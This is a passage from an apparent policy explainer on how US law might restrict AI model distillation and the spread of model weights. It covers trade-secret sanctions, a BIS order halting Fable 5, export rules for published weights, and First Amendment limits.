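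IAPS also suggests using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2022 law that provides for sanctions on foreigners who commit significant trade-secret theft. The government would have to treat distillation as trade-secret theft, which is easier to argue for hidden reasoning than for ordinary answers. Unlike Anthropic in a lawsuit, officials would not have to convince a jury, but they would still need good evidence. The government has published none for its claim that Kimi K3 learned from Fable 5.

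### Models that people have already downloaded

The June order was a single letter, and it quickly stopped Fable 5 everywhere because the model ran only on computers belonging to Anthropic and a few large cloud companies. If Anthropic had already published the weights, BIS could not easily have required the people who downloaded them to get licences, because published software is generally outside the export regulations.

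Congress or BIS could change that. The regulations already make an exception for files that let a machine produce a gun, which stay controlled even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for the weights of dangerous models would at least let the government act against American websites that distributed them. But gun files still circulate, and websites in other countries have little reason to obey. American companies might be unable to use a model that foreign competitors and criminals could download freely.

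A licence requirement would be more useful before publication, while the developer still has the only copy, but the government would have to defend it under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export controls on encryption, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights might get less protection, since nobody can read them. Even if the requirement survived in court, it would bind mainly American developers, and GLM-5.3 came from a Chinese developer, Z.ai. American export law can make it harder for Z.ai to get chips for GLM-5.3's successor, but it cannot require the company to ask permission before publishing the weights.
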